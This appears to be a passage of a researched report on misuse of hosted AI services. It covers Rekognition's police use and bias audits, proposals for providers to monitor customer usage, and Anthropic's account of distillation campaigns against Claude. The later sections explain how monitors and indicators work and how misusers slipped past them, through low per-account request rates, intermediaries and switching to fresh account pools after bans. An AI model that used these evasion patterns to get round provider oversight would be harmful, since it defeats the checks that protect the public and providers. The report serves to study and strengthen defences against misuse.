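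The test's main weakness is that nobody ran the repaired code. A repair that looks right can still fail if the provider rejects a setting. Running the code would have required each project's private data and cloud accounts, and it would have been expensive.

Galappaththi, Ribeiro and Nadi (2025), in *Detecting and Fixing API Misuses of Data Science Libraries*, did run the repairs, for 38 misuses of libraries that run on a developer's own computer. They counted a repair as successful only if it solved the problem without causing new errors. Their best model fixed 51% of the misuses when the researchers supplied the relevant documentation and details of the data, and 39% when it had to find that information itself. The lower rates don't prove that Ben Amor's annotators were too generous, because the models in this study also had to work out what was wrong, which Ben Amor's prompt had told the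 model.

Better models won't solve the problem of unnecessary warnings. If MLmisFinder flags a classroom demonstration for not monitoring data drift, a capable model will add the monitoring, and the customer will have more code to maintain and perhaps a larger bill.

### What providers can build into their services

Providers can prevent some mistakes by automating choices that developers often get wrong. Wan and colleagues demonstrated this with wrappers, small functions that sit between an application and a service. Their image wrapper shrinks large pictures to 640 by 480 pixels before sending them. The language wrapper joins short texts to avoid paying for many tiny requests, and splits long ones into a batch. The speech wrapper sends short recordings to the synchronous service and longer ones to a streaming service, which transcribes audio as it arrives. A provider could include the same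 functions in the software it gives developers, and update them when its limits change.

Wrappers can also make the wrong choice. Wan and colleagues limited the language wrapper to tasks such as finding names, where splitting a text barely affects the result. They tested the effect of image size using photographs in four categories, including dogs and butterflies. An application that reads small print could lose accuracy if a wrapper shrank its images, so developers need a way to turn resizing off.

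Safer defaults have similar trade-offs. Amazon SageMaker could turn on automatic scaling for every new application, which would prevent slowdowns at busy times but might surprise a customer with a large bill. A default limit on the number of extra computers would reduce that risk. Amazon's schema alerts are easier to justify as a default, because an unnecessary alert is only a minor inconvenience to the developer.

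Clearer outputs would help developers avoid errors like JournalBot's. Google could return a word such as "negative", "neutral" or "mixed" alongside the score and magnitude. Beginners could use the word, and developers with unusual needs could still set their own cut-offs.

Providers are also well placed to warn customers, since they receive the requests and don't have to infer usage from code. A provider could tell a customer that an application keeps sending one-second audio clips, each billed as 15 seconds. The provider would lose some revenue, which may weaken its incentive to build such warnings. Ben Amor suggests providers could also detect when a customer is about to overwrite a model without keeping the old version.

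Better documentation is the easiest remedy, and some of the missing information is basic. Ben Amor quotes a developer on Stack Overflow who couldn't find out how many simultaneous requests an Azure service allowed and settled on ten after repeated errors. Publishing the limit would have solved that problem. But developers ignored Google's published advice on image size, so a provider that can resize images automatically should do so rather than rely on documentation.

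### What customers have to do themselves

Only the customer knows what an application is for. A provider can't tell from a picture of a fridge whether the customer wants one label or a list of everything inside. The customer can check whether the service returns the right kind of result by testing it on a few photographs of full shelves. A similar test with dull diary entries would have exposed JournalBot's mistake.

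Software can do some of this testing. *Keeper* plugs into a developer's code editor and creates test inputs for applications that use machine-learning services, partly by using search engines. When an application misbehaves, Keeper tries changing how the application calls the service. Unlike a checker that only reads code, it can reveal mistakes that appear only with particular inputs.

Customers also have to decide what to do when an input is unsuitable. Of the 100 language-model applications that Shao and colleagues examined, 83 didn't check the format of inputs and 85 could send their model more text than it accepts. A provider can reject an overlong document, but the customer must decide whether to shorten it, split it or ask the end user for a different one.

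In Ben Amor's survey of 50 practitioners, 66% recommended keeping up with best practices and providers' standards, 64% recommended checking data quality, and 58% recommended regular reviews of model and system performance. Alerts, code review by colleagues and work with subject experts each had 48%. Respondents chose from a list the researchers had prepared, so the percentages measure how much practitioners favour each remedy and don't establish whether it reduces errors.

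These remedies take time and skilled staff, and many customers use a hosted service so that they won't need either. An automatic checker can reduce this work. MLmisFinder takes about 50 seconds per project on average, which is fast enough to run whenever a developer proposes a change, and Ben Amor suggests that GitHub could offer such checks itself. But developers would probably start ignoring a checker that gave 98% of projects the same warning. A team using one could turn off the rules that don't apply to its application and have a colleague review the remaining warnings before anyone changes the code.

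## Face recognition sold on demand to police

Amazon Rekognition is a hosted service that analyses photographs and video and can compare faces. AWS launched it in late 2016, and within months a sheriff's office in Oregon was using it to identify suspects. The case involves both kinds of misuse, because a badly built search tool can point officers to the wrong person and an accurate one can help them track people who have done nothing wrong.

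To search for a face, a customer first uploads photographs of known people. Rekognition converts each face into a list of numbers, called a face vector, and stores it. When the customer submits a photograph of an unknown person, the service converts that face in the same way and returns the stored faces with the most similar vectors, each with a confidence score of up to 100%. The confidence threshold is the minimum score that counts as a match.

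### A search tool built in three weeks

The Washington County Sheriff's Office was the first US law enforcement agency known to use Rekognition, according to the Daily Herald's *How Amazon's facial-recognition technology is supercharging local police*, a reprint of a 2019 Washington Post report. Chris Adzima, a former eBay programmer, had joined the office to work on an iPhone app for tracking inmates' behaviour. He got a face-search system running in less than three weeks. The office spent about $700 to upload its first large batch of jail photographs, then about $7 a month to search a collection that grew to more than 300,000.

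Accounts of the early use differ. The Post says use began in late 2017, but Route Fifty (2017) described the system as already in use that June. Willamette Week's *Amazon Sold Powerful Facial Recognition Software to the Washington County Sheriff* (2018) reports up to 20 searches a day, based on emails obtained by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil-rights organisation. Deputies told the Post they had logged more than 1,000 searches in 2018, or about three a day. Both figures could be right if deputies ran 20 searches only on busy days.

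Adzima raised the risk of error by leaving the confidence scores off the results page and making the system show five faces for every search, however weak the resemblance. He said that when a search found nothing, deputies wondered whether they had made a mistake. But if the five faces belong to different people, at least four are wrong, and all five are wrong when the suspect isn't in the database.

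*About-Face*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, compares face searches with eyewitness line-ups. In a line-up, good practice is to warn witnesses that the suspect may not be there, so that they don't feel obliged to choose the person who looks most similar. But when Washington County's deputies ran a face search, they always got a list of five possible matches. They could also search with an artist's sketch. Their training consisted of a printed policy and a short slide presentation.

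Stricter default settings would not have prevented this, because Adzima overrode a preset to make the tool easier to use, rather than overlooking it as many developers in the code studies did.

The case only partly supports the idea that self-service access removes a chance to intervene. Adzima said that Amazon's account executives noticed when he began sending large amounts of image data, and that some were surprised he was using the service for police work. But they were also excited. One told him he was "AWS-famous now" and asked to introduce him to an executive at a company that makes police body cameras. These employees' job was to sell the service, and contact with a provider protects the public only if its staff have some reason to object.

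It is hard to tell how much harm the searches caused. Sheriff's officials credited Rekognition with dozens of arrests, but a public-records request produced only nine case reports that mentioned face recognition. Deputies did not have to record its use. Deputies and public defenders said that nobody had challenged an arrest over a mistaken match. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because defendants can't challenge a search they don't know about.

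Critics also object to searches that correctly identify someone. In one case, an inmate's girlfriend mentioned on a jail phone that there was a warrant for her arrest. Deputies found an old Facebook video of her singing, identified her from it, and arrested her within days. Supporters can reasonably call this good detective work, but the ACLU worries that the same ability would let a government identify protesters or worshippers. The sheriff's policy prohibited mass surveillance and monitoring people for their religion, politics or race, but the sheriff's office had written the policy and could change it.

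Orlando's police ran the other early pilot, using Rekognition on live video. Detrick (2018), in *The Orlando Police Department Is Ending Its Test of Amazon Facial Recognition*, reported that the city would not renew its contract, after criticism from civil liberties groups and some Amazon investors. POGO later wrote that a pilot was under way there.

### The ACLU's test on members of Congress

In July 2018 the ACLU published a test of Rekognition, the face recognition service that Amazon was selling to the public. *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (Snow, 2018) explains that the organisation built a database of 25,000 publicly available arrest photographs and searched it with a picture of every member of the House and Senate. The test used Amazon's default settings and cost $12.33. Rekognition wrongly matched 28 of the 535 politicians, about one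 in 19, with people who had been arrested.

Nearly 40% of the 28 false matches (which implies 11) were of people of colour, who made up about 20% of Congress. If race had made no difference, a share at least that high would occur less than 2% of the time. The algorithm may not be the only cause, because a database with many photographs of Black and Latino people offers more possible lookalikes for Black and Latino politicians. Snow does not give the database's racial make-up. Comparitech, a technology review site that repeated the test with US and British politicians, had to use other arrest photographs because the ACLU had not published its data.

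Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the wrong setting. Matt Wood, AWS's general manager for artificial intelligence, wrote in *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (2018) that the default confidence threshold of 80% suited many general purposes, but that police should use at least 99% and treat a match as only one piece of evidence. According to Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018), a company spokesperson had given a lower figure of 95% and said that 80% was acceptable for pictures of hot dogs or chairs. Amazon also reran the test on a larger dataset and reported no false matches.

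Amazon's objection to the number 28 is reasonable, because that number is weak evidence about a police force that uses a 99% threshold and checks each match carefully. The objection is less convincing as a defence of how police used the service. The best-known police customer displayed no scores, so its deputies could not have followed Amazon's advice about thresholds. POGO also found that Amazon had privately encouraged police to use lower thresholds for investigative work, defended this when it became public, and then returned to its stricter recommendation.

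### What a confidence threshold does

A match's score rates how closely two faces resemble each other on a scale specific to one system, so the same number from another company's software could mean something else. A score of 80% doesn't mean that the match has an 80% chance of being right. Route Fifty's 2017 article may have confused the score with that probability when it wrote of matches with at least "80 percent accuracy".

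Raising the threshold removes false matches but also some correct ones. The invented figures below show this trade-off for 100 searches, where the suspect is in the database in 60 of them.

| Threshold | Suspects found | Suspects missed | Searches with a false match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 57 | 3 | 20 |
| 95% | 51 | 9 | 5 |
| 99% | 42 | 18 | 1 |

The best setting depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Someone looking for holiday pictures of a cousin would probably choose 80%, since a wrong picture takes a second to dismiss. In a police search, a false match can send officers to an innocent person's home, and a missed match may leave a crime unsolved.

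The ACLU and Amazon both reported only false matches, which any system can avoid by rejecting every face. Neither said how often Rekognition failed to find a person who was in the database, so their results can't show how many more people the stricter threshold would miss.

The number of false matches also depends on the size of the database. Searching for 535 people among 25,000 photographs requires about 13.4 million comparisons. If a threshold allowed one false match per million comparisons, the test would produce about 13. A stricter threshold that allowed one per 100 million would produce about 0.1 on average, so most tests of that size would produce none. The ACLU's 28 false matches work out to about one per 480,000 comparisons.

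That is a tiny error rate for a single comparison, but each search of Washington County's database involved about 300,000 comparisons. At the ACLU's rate, 1,000 searches would produce about 630 false matches, while at a rate of one in 100 million they would produce three. The real numbers could be higher or lower, because police often search with blurred or partly hidden faces instead of clear portraits.

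### An audit of face analysis

Rekognition has a separate feature that describes a face instead of matching it, for instance by guessing the person's gender. In 2019 Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini published an audit of this feature and its competitors. It followed up a 2018 study, Gender Shades, in which Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested services from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ on portraits of members of parliament.

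For the new audit, Raji and Buolamwini sent the portraits to the same three services and to two others, Amazon's and Kairos's, in August 2018. They used the APIs as a developer would, then calculated each service's error rate for darker- and lighter-skinned women and men. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between the highest and lowest of these rates for each service.

| Company | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
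|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4 |

Amazon's service made no errors on lighter-skinned men but misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women. The three companies in the first study had released new versions and narrowed the gaps in error rates between groups, which suggests that public criticism can push providers to improve. The comparison doesn't prove this, because nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, and they may have been improving too.

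Wood disputed the audit in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. His main objection was that analysing a face and recognising it are different tasks, with different technology and training data. He is right, and the 31.4% does not measure how often Rekognition mistakes one woman for another. But racial gaps are common in face matching too. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms from across the industry, false matches in one-to-one comparisons were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. As of April 2019, Amazon had declined to submit Rekognition for the institute's tests.

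Wood also wrote that the researchers had used an old version, from before Amazon made major improvements in November 2018. That limits what the audit can show about the product in 2019, but customers were using the older version in August. A third complaint was that the researchers did not state their confidence threshold. They had accepted whichever gender label scored higher, as a developer might. The threshold can greatly affect the measured error rate. IBM counted only answers with a confidence above 99% on its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, while the auditors found 17%.

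Amazon's own test used 12,000 photographs, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups. Wood reported no significant difference in accuracy between the groups but gave no error rates, so outsiders can't compare the result with the audit's.

Public audits may also improve only what they measure. *Saving Face* (2020) found that Amazon's and Microsoft's services had their smallest gaps between groups in gender classification, the task on which auditors had publicly tested both companies. Police can therefore learn little about a service's face matching from improvements in its gender classification.

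### Why a general service can be unfair in a particular setting

A provider could fix every fault that auditors report and still sell a service that treats some people unfairly. Lewicki, Lee and colleagues (2023) argue in *Out of Context* that fairness depends on where and how a customer uses a model, which the provider of a general-purpose service usually doesn't know. Adzima recalled that Amazon, for example, had no firm idea of how people would use Rekognition.

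To illustrate the problem, Lewicki and colleagues sent photographs of faces to four services that estimate age. They measured how many years off the estimates were on average, whether too high or too low. Each range below covers the results for Asian, Black, Indian and white people.

| Service | All ages | Under 15 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.2–9.2 | 1.4–5.3 | 16.5–21.9 |
| Baidu | 5.3–7.9 | 1.2–3.3 | 11.1–16.2 |
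| Face++ | 6.7–8.7 | 3.2–13.6 | 6.9–9.8 |
| Microsoft | 5.2–5.9 | 1.1–2.1 | 9.6–12.2 |

Across all ages, the figures show only modest differences between racial groups, so a provider that checked race alone might have been satisfied. The large errors appear when age is considered as well. They also affect customers differently. Of the four services, Microsoft's would suit a website that keeps out children, while Face++ would be better for a shop that gives discounts to pensioners. Lewicki and colleagues write that every service did worse with people over 60, but in their own figures Face++ was more accurate for white people over 60 than for younger white people.

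More varied training photographs could reduce some of these errors, but they can't settle questions on which people disagree, such as how beautiful a face is. Baidu and Face++ both sold a feature that scores beauty. Baidu gave each face one score, while Face++ gave two, supposedly from a male and a female point of view. Any dating app that used either feature would adopt its provider's idea of beauty.

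Many hiring services that claim to be fair rely on the US "four-fifths rule", under which a selection process is suspect if one group passes at less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group. The EU and Britain have no equivalent rule, so a British employer who buys such a service may get assurances based on a standard that British law doesn't use.

Customers who train their own model have more control, but the tools can still select a model for them. Lewicki and colleagues used Microsoft's automatic model-building service on three public datasets. It recommended the most accurate model, although it had often built a fairer one that was only slightly less accurate. On German credit records, the recommended model and a fairer alternative differed by up to 12% on a measure of bias between men and women. Microsoft let customers see the alternatives, but Google's equivalent service provided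 only the model it had selected.

These experiments show that a service can be unsuitable for a particular use, but not how often customers have harmed anyone as a result, because Lewicki and colleagues did not study real applications. Organisations that build their own models can make the same errors, but they can inspect and change the training data, which customers of a ready-made service usually can't.

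Lewicki and colleagues recommend that providers publish what they designed a service for and where it performs badly, and that they consider restricting it to regions or industries where it works well. Customers should test a service on their own material before relying on it. The ACLU's $12.33 bill suggests testing needn't be expensive. A sheriff's office could run a few hundred old surveillance pictures of people it has already identified through the service and count the false and missed matches.

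### What the providers restricted

Google acted first, saying in December 2018 that its cloud division would not sell general-purpose face recognition until it had worked through the technical and policy questions. Google still offered face detection, which finds a face in a picture without identifying the person, and customers could still rent its computers to run another developer's face-recognition model.

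Microsoft at first decided case by case which customers could use its face recognition. Its president, Brad Smith, said in April 2019 that the company had refused a California police agency that wanted to scan the face of everyone its officers pulled over, but had approved the technology for a US prison. In June 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Microsoft said it would not sell face recognition to US police until Congress regulated it, and IBM left the face recognition market.

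Two years later, Microsoft started requiring customers to apply for access to face recognition and explain how they would use it. It also announced that it would withdraw features for guessing a person's emotions, gender or age. Withdrawing a feature is easier to enforce than approving its users, because an approved customer can later use it for a purpose they didn't describe. Google and Microsoft may have changed the details of these policies since announcing them.

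Amazon also acted in June 2020, with a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition's face recognition. Reuters' *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021) reported that the company had extended the ban until further notice. AWS's service terms of May 2026 still included the ban, but it is narrower than the original announcement suggested. It applies to police departments that use the face-comparison feature in criminal investigations and exempts searches for missing people.

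Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* found that, in archived copies of the terms, the words "criminal investigations" first appeared in one from 26 June 2020, about two weeks after the announcement. The article followed a US government disclosure in January 2024 that the FBI was using Rekognition to find nudity, weapons and explosives in images. Amazon said nothing in the disclosure violated the moratorium, and the FBI would not say whether it could use Rekognition's face features.

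The terms don't make clear which agencies the moratorium covers. They define a "law enforcement agency" as a government body that mainly investigates crimes, makes arrests and prosecutes people, and they set conditions for such agencies to use face comparison in criminal investigations. Those conditions would be pointless if the moratorium covered every such agency. But the section on Rekognition doesn't define "police department", so it's unclear whether the FBI or a sheriff's office counts as one.

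Agencies outside the ban must have a trained person examine the evidence independently before taking action that could affect someone's civil liberties. They must also publish how they use face recognition and, except in emergencies, get an independent review, such as a court order, before tracking a person over time. These rules would have addressed some of the problems in Washington County, including limited training and a lack of public disclosure. The rules don't set a minimum confidence threshold, so 99% remains a recommendation.

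An AWS team also promoted partner companies' surveillance products, including licence-plate tracking and weapons detection, to police on the US West Coast, according to emails described in Biometric Update's *Amazon's quiet rise as a power broker in police surveillance*. The moratorium doesn't apply to these products because it covers only one feature of Rekognition. It also doesn't affect Amazon's competitors, some of which kept selling face recognition to police in 2020, according to *Tech Giants Face Off With Police*. At least 52 state or local agencies had used contractors' systems by 2016, before Rekognition was available. Amazon's service therefore probably made the most difference to agencies like Washington County's, which had one interested programmer and little money.

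Outsiders can't easily check whether Amazon enforces its ban. Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition* reports on a British lawsuit in which a former employee, Charles Forrest, alleges that Amazon sold the service to UK police despite the ban. Amazon denies breaking its promise. Amazon could check the names on its accounts, but a contractor might use an account in the contractor's name to run searches for a police force. To find such a customer, Amazon would have to look for signs of surveillance in the pattern of requests, as Javadi and colleagues propose.

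## A proposal for providers to monitor their customers' usage

Javadi and colleagues published their proposal in 2020. It starts from the fact that even a provider that never talks to its customers has to record their usage to bill them. At the time, Microsoft, Google and Amazon all charged for vision services according to use. Google charged for every feature a customer applied to an image, so finding both faces and text in one picture counted twice. Amazon charged for each image and for each set of face vectors it stored. A provider could search these billing records for patterns that suggest misuse, without asking customers to explain their projects before signing up.

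Javadi and colleagues chose to fit their proposal to the self-service access that providers already sell, which they regard as well established. They expect providers to want monitoring for their own reasons, such as avoiding embarrassment if a notorious application advertises that it runs on their model. Two providers already had limits that could hinder surveillance. Microsoft, which helped fund the researchers' group, restricted how fast customers could send requests to its face service. Amazon's service detected at most 100 faces in a picture, though Amazon may have had other reasons for that limit.

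### From billing records to alerts

Providers already run what Javadi and colleagues call an operational monitor, which collects data for billing and managing performance. The proposal adds two components. The Audit Informer gathers the monitor's data and any other data the provider chooses to collect. The Misuse Detector checks this data against a set of indicators, which are patterns of behaviour that may deserve attention but don't prove misuse. When it finds one, it alerts the provider so that the provider can investigate.

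The information ranges from routine to very private. Metadata includes when a request arrived, which internet address it came from and how large it was, but not its content. The content is the picture or recording, along with the service's answer. Processing a request also creates by-products, such as face vectors. The provider can derive summaries from all of these, for example a profile of what a typical customer does.

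Suppose two customers each send 10,000 pictures a day to a face service. One controls the door of an office with 200 staff, and the other has a camera on a shopping street. Their metadata could look almost the same. The provider could tell them apart by looking at the pictures, but that would expose everyone in them. It can instead use the vectors that the service produces as a by-product of analysing the faces. Vectors of the same person's face lie close together, so the provider can sort them into clusters and count the clusters. The office would produce about 200, and the street thousands. The provider learns roughly how many people each customer is looking at without learning who they are, although it has to keep the vectors long enough to compare them.

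The researchers tried this method for a 2021 follow-up. *Monitoring AI Services for Misuse* (Javadi, Norval and colleagues) reports that clustering shows promise for counting the different faces that a service has processed. The researchers had no provider's records to work with, and Javadi's 2020 talk about the project, *Usage Pattern Monitoring for the misuse of ‘Artificial Intelligence as a Service’*, lists the lack of real-world data among its challenges. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a provider could count faces, but it couldn't show whether the count would lead the provider to people who are misusing the service.

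### Five indicators for vision services

Javadi and colleagues give examples of possible indicators for face and object recognition. The first three columns of the table below come from their proposal, and the last describes an innocent customer who might trigger the same alert.

| Indicator | Concern | Example of the pattern | Innocent customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many requests to a face service | Surveillance of a population | Face recognition running on a large scale | A photo-storage company sorting its users' holiday albums |
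| Many faces in one image or video | Surveillance of a population | Analysis of crowds | A photographer who covers graduations |
| Many different faces over time | Surveillance of a population | A steady stream of new people | A bank checking new customers against their passports |
| Many attempts to identify one person | Threat to that person's privacy | One face sought in pictures from many settings | An actor's agent looking for adverts that use the actor's face without permission |
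| Objects on a watch list | Controversial application | Placards or violence, especially alongside faces | A newspaper cataloguing its picture archive |

The case of Washington County gives a rough idea of how these indicators might perform. Its deputies ran at most about 20 searches a day, so an alert for high request rates would probably have missed them. An alert for many different faces could have caught the upload of jail photographs, but Amazon's account executives noticed that upload anyway, and some were excited by it.

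Most of the indicators also depend on the volume of use, and some serious misuse needs very little. The 2021 follow-up cites a case in which criminals used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice and demand a transfer of €220,000. A few minutes of synthetic speech may be enough for such a call, and the speech service's provider would probably notice nothing unusual.

### Misuse that nobody predicted

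Indicators like these detect only misuse that the provider has anticipated. To find other misuse, Javadi and colleagues suggest looking for unusual behaviour, as security software does when it searches network traffic for signs of a break-in. The provider can compare a customer's current usage with its past usage. If a shop has used object recognition for two years to count stock and suddenly starts sending thousands of images of faces, the provider might check why. The provider can also compare customers with each other by grouping similar patterns of use and examining those that fit no group.

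Comparing customers with one another assumes that most of them behave properly. If a kind of misuse is common, it forms its own group and looks normal. The method also flags new kinds of use, so the first company to use a service for something useful would attract the same attention as the first to use it for something harmful. Comparing a customer's usage with its own past usage avoids some of these problems but doesn't help with new accounts.

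The follow-up sets out a taxonomy of the decisions a provider must make to build such monitoring. The provider must decide whether the system reads content or only metadata, whether it looks for known traits of misuse or for anything unusual, and whether it studies each customer alone or compares them all, which requires more computing. The provider must also decide how long to keep the records, and consider how easily customers could evade an indicator. These decisions affect one another. For example, a system that counts different faces over a year needs a year of sensitive records, whereas one that measures request rates can discard almost everything within a day.

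### Why most alerts would be false

Even an accurate indicator can produce mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose a provider has 100,000 customers, of whom 100 misuse the service. Its indicator correctly flags 90 of the misusers (90%) and wrongly flags 999 of the other customers (1%).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misusers | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other customers | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
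| All customers | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 flagged customers, or about 8%, are misusing the service. The rest are innocent customers, who outnumber misusers 999 to one, so wrongly flagging even 1% of them produces far more false alarms than correct ones. If the provider automatically banned every flagged account, it would cut off about 11 innocent customers for each misuser, including some businesses whose products depend on the service.

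The indicator is still useful to a provider that employs people to review its alerts. A reviewer would find about one misuser in every 12 flagged accounts, compared with one in every 1,000 accounts picked at random. At half an hour per account, checking all 1,089 flagged accounts would take one person about 545 hours, or nearly 14 working weeks. Checking every customer would take 50,000 hours.

A second indicator could greatly reduce the false alarms, but only if it made different mistakes from the first. If it were equally accurate and its errors were unrelated to the first's, 81 misusers and about 10 innocent customers would trigger both. In practice, the errors would often coincide. For example, the graduation photographer sends many pictures, each containing many faces the service has never processed before, and so might trigger all three surveillance indicators.

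The right response also depends on how much damage it does when the alert is wrong. LawAI, a legal think tank, describes a range of responses available to AI providers, from warnings through restricted access to bans. A provider can ask a flagged customer to explain their project, which takes an honest customer a few minutes. Automatically blocking a single request can be reasonable when a mistake would do little damage or the possible harm from misuse is extreme. Closing an account calls for stronger evidence and usually human review.

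### How providers monitor now

Companies that offer large language models now do much of what the proposal described, and they examine content as well as patterns of use. They rely heavily on classifiers, models that sort requests or answers into categories such as permitted and prohibited. Anthropic's undated statement *Preventing and monitoring model misuse* describes a division of labour that fits the arithmetic above, in which rules and thresholds trigger automated action while employees audit the classifiers and decide difficult cases.

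Classifiers that read one exchange at a time miss harm that appears only across many exchanges. *Clio* (2024) describes an Anthropic system that groups similar conversations so that staff can look for suspicious clusters. A small number of authorised employees reviewed the flagged conversations in those clusters. The system revealed networks of accounts coordinating abuse and accounts reselling access to Claude. It resembles the grouping of customers that Javadi and colleagues had explored, except that it starts from what people write.

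Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a more recent example. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run fake people on more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April, more than 4,700 of these personas talked to at least 25,000 people. Claude's instructions resembled those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and no single exchange showed the deception or the payments. The studio's use of many short-lived accounts was a more useful sign of misuse. Anthropic writes that its general systems for detecting account abuse often disrupt accounts like these. It banned the accounts and shared its findings with other AI companies whose models the studio was using.

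Classifiers also struggle with research that can be used either to help or to hurt people. One researcher used Claude to build a catalogue of venom toxins and a system for designing new ones, saying the aim was to find painkillers and antidepressants. Anthropic's biology classifier, which was designed to keep novices away from known biological weapons, let most of this through. Anthropic concluded that a classifier can't reliably infer a user's intentions in such technical fields. It eventually banned the account for using Claude from an unsupported region, which it could establish without judging the science.

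Monitoring can also catch improper use. The Alan Turing Institute's *API Usage Pattern Monitoring* gives the example of a clinic that sends elderly patients' data to a diagnostic model meant for children. A false alarm about such use leads to little more than an unnecessary email.

### Copying a model through mass queries

Copying a model is hard to detect through usage monitoring because each request can look harmless. The usual method is distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a strong model, saves the answers, and trains another model to produce similar ones. This is a standard technique. *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026) reports that Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat research, told Bloomberg that the company uses it to improve its own models. Anthropic objects to large-scale, covert distillation by companies that don't have its permission.

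Javadi and colleagues also discuss customers who try to work out a model's training data or decision rules from its answers. They note that such customers might coordinate several accounts, and that a provider could try to detect this by looking for anomalies across accounts.

Anthropic first accused Chinese companies of large-scale distillation in February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported the company's claim that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated over 16 million exchanges (requests and their answers) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, Anthropic named seven Chinese developers. Five of them appear below with the number of exchanges Anthropic attributed to each.

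| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | More than 3,500 at the peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 for almost 300,000 requests in ten days |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | No figure |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 over ten days |
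| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

The companies' totals cover periods too different in length to be ranked against each other. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's but covers two weeks instead of three months, so DeepSeek's daily rate was more than three times as high. SenseTime and MiniMax mostly worked through intermediaries. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax set up a shell company that resold access to American models, apparently to collect users' exchanges with them.

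An indicator's success depends heavily on what it measures. At Alibaba's peak, each account averaged roughly 850 exchanges a day, which a simple alert for heavy use might catch. Moonshot's accounts averaged fewer than six a day, which few people would call suspicious. Anthropic alleges that these were real questions that Moonshot's own customers had asked its Kimi models, and that Moonshot secretly passed them to Claude, displayed Claude's answers and saved some of the exchanges for training. A provider could detect this only by finding links between accounts.

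Anthropic uses metadata to look for such links and tries to trace related accounts to one organisation, so that it can act against them together. When it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Some accounts in that pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic has built classifiers to detect attempts to extract Claude's abilities, and it now gives users a summary of Claude's reasoning, which is less useful for training than the full version. It can also require proof of identity when its systems detect signs of resale or use from an unsupported country.

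It is hard to tell from this how well the monitoring works. It uncovered campaigns that no single request would have revealed, but only after Claude had answered a great many requests. In June, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reported nearly 29 million exchanges for Alibaba between April and June. The September figure for May to July is more than five times as high. Copying may have grown, or Anthropic may have become better at recognising it. Anthropic doesn't estimate how many campaigns it missed or how many innocent accounts it banned, so nobody outside the company can fill in the equivalent of the table of 100,000 customers.

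### How far to trust the accusations

Anthropic's counts are good evidence that it received an enormous number of suspicious requests. The evidence about who sent them is harder to assess. The requests came through intermediaries, and Anthropic has not published the records that would let others check its attributions, though it says it has high confidence in them. It also competes with the companies it accuses. The counts also don't measure how much of any Chinese model's ability came from Claude.

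The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations two days before Anthropic's September report. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), calls distillation the core of these companies' strategy and claims that they also copied models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Parts of the advisory are careless. For example, it lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but both were released after that.

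The accused companies have said little. 林, citing Bloomberg, reports that Moonshot declined to comment on Anthropic's report and that DeepSeek did not answer an enquiry made outside office hours. In February, TechInformed found no public response from any of the three companies then accused. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) reported that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to questions about the agencies' advisory.

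A Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson called the agencies' claims groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, according to Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, published by the state-run Global Times. The ministry is right about the technique, but that doesn't answer the allegation about fake accounts. After Anthropic's report, the foreign ministry said it opposed distortions of fact and smears against China, as Hong Kong's Now財經台 reported in *【AI大戰】Anthropic:阿里「蒸餾」攻擊最猛烈 月之暗面借Claude「過橋」*. Doubts from independent researchers carry more weight. In July, researchers pointed to a lack of evidence for American claims that Moonshot distilled its Kimi K3 model, as Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*. Anthropic's September account is more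 specific than those claims, but readers still have to trust the company's own analysis.

### Objections to monitoring

**Customers' confidentiality.** Javadi and colleagues acknowledge that customers may refuse monitoring, especially if their work is commercially sensitive. Anthropic's investigation shows how much a provider can see. In requests it attributes to Moonshot and DeepSeek, Anthropic found internal code and working passwords from several Chinese companies, the plans for a company's main AI programme, and footage of one person from hundreds of street cameras. The people who submitted this material apparently didn't know that Anthropic would receive it. Ordinary customers know which provider they are using, but they may still worry about what its staff can read, particularly if the provider sells competing products.

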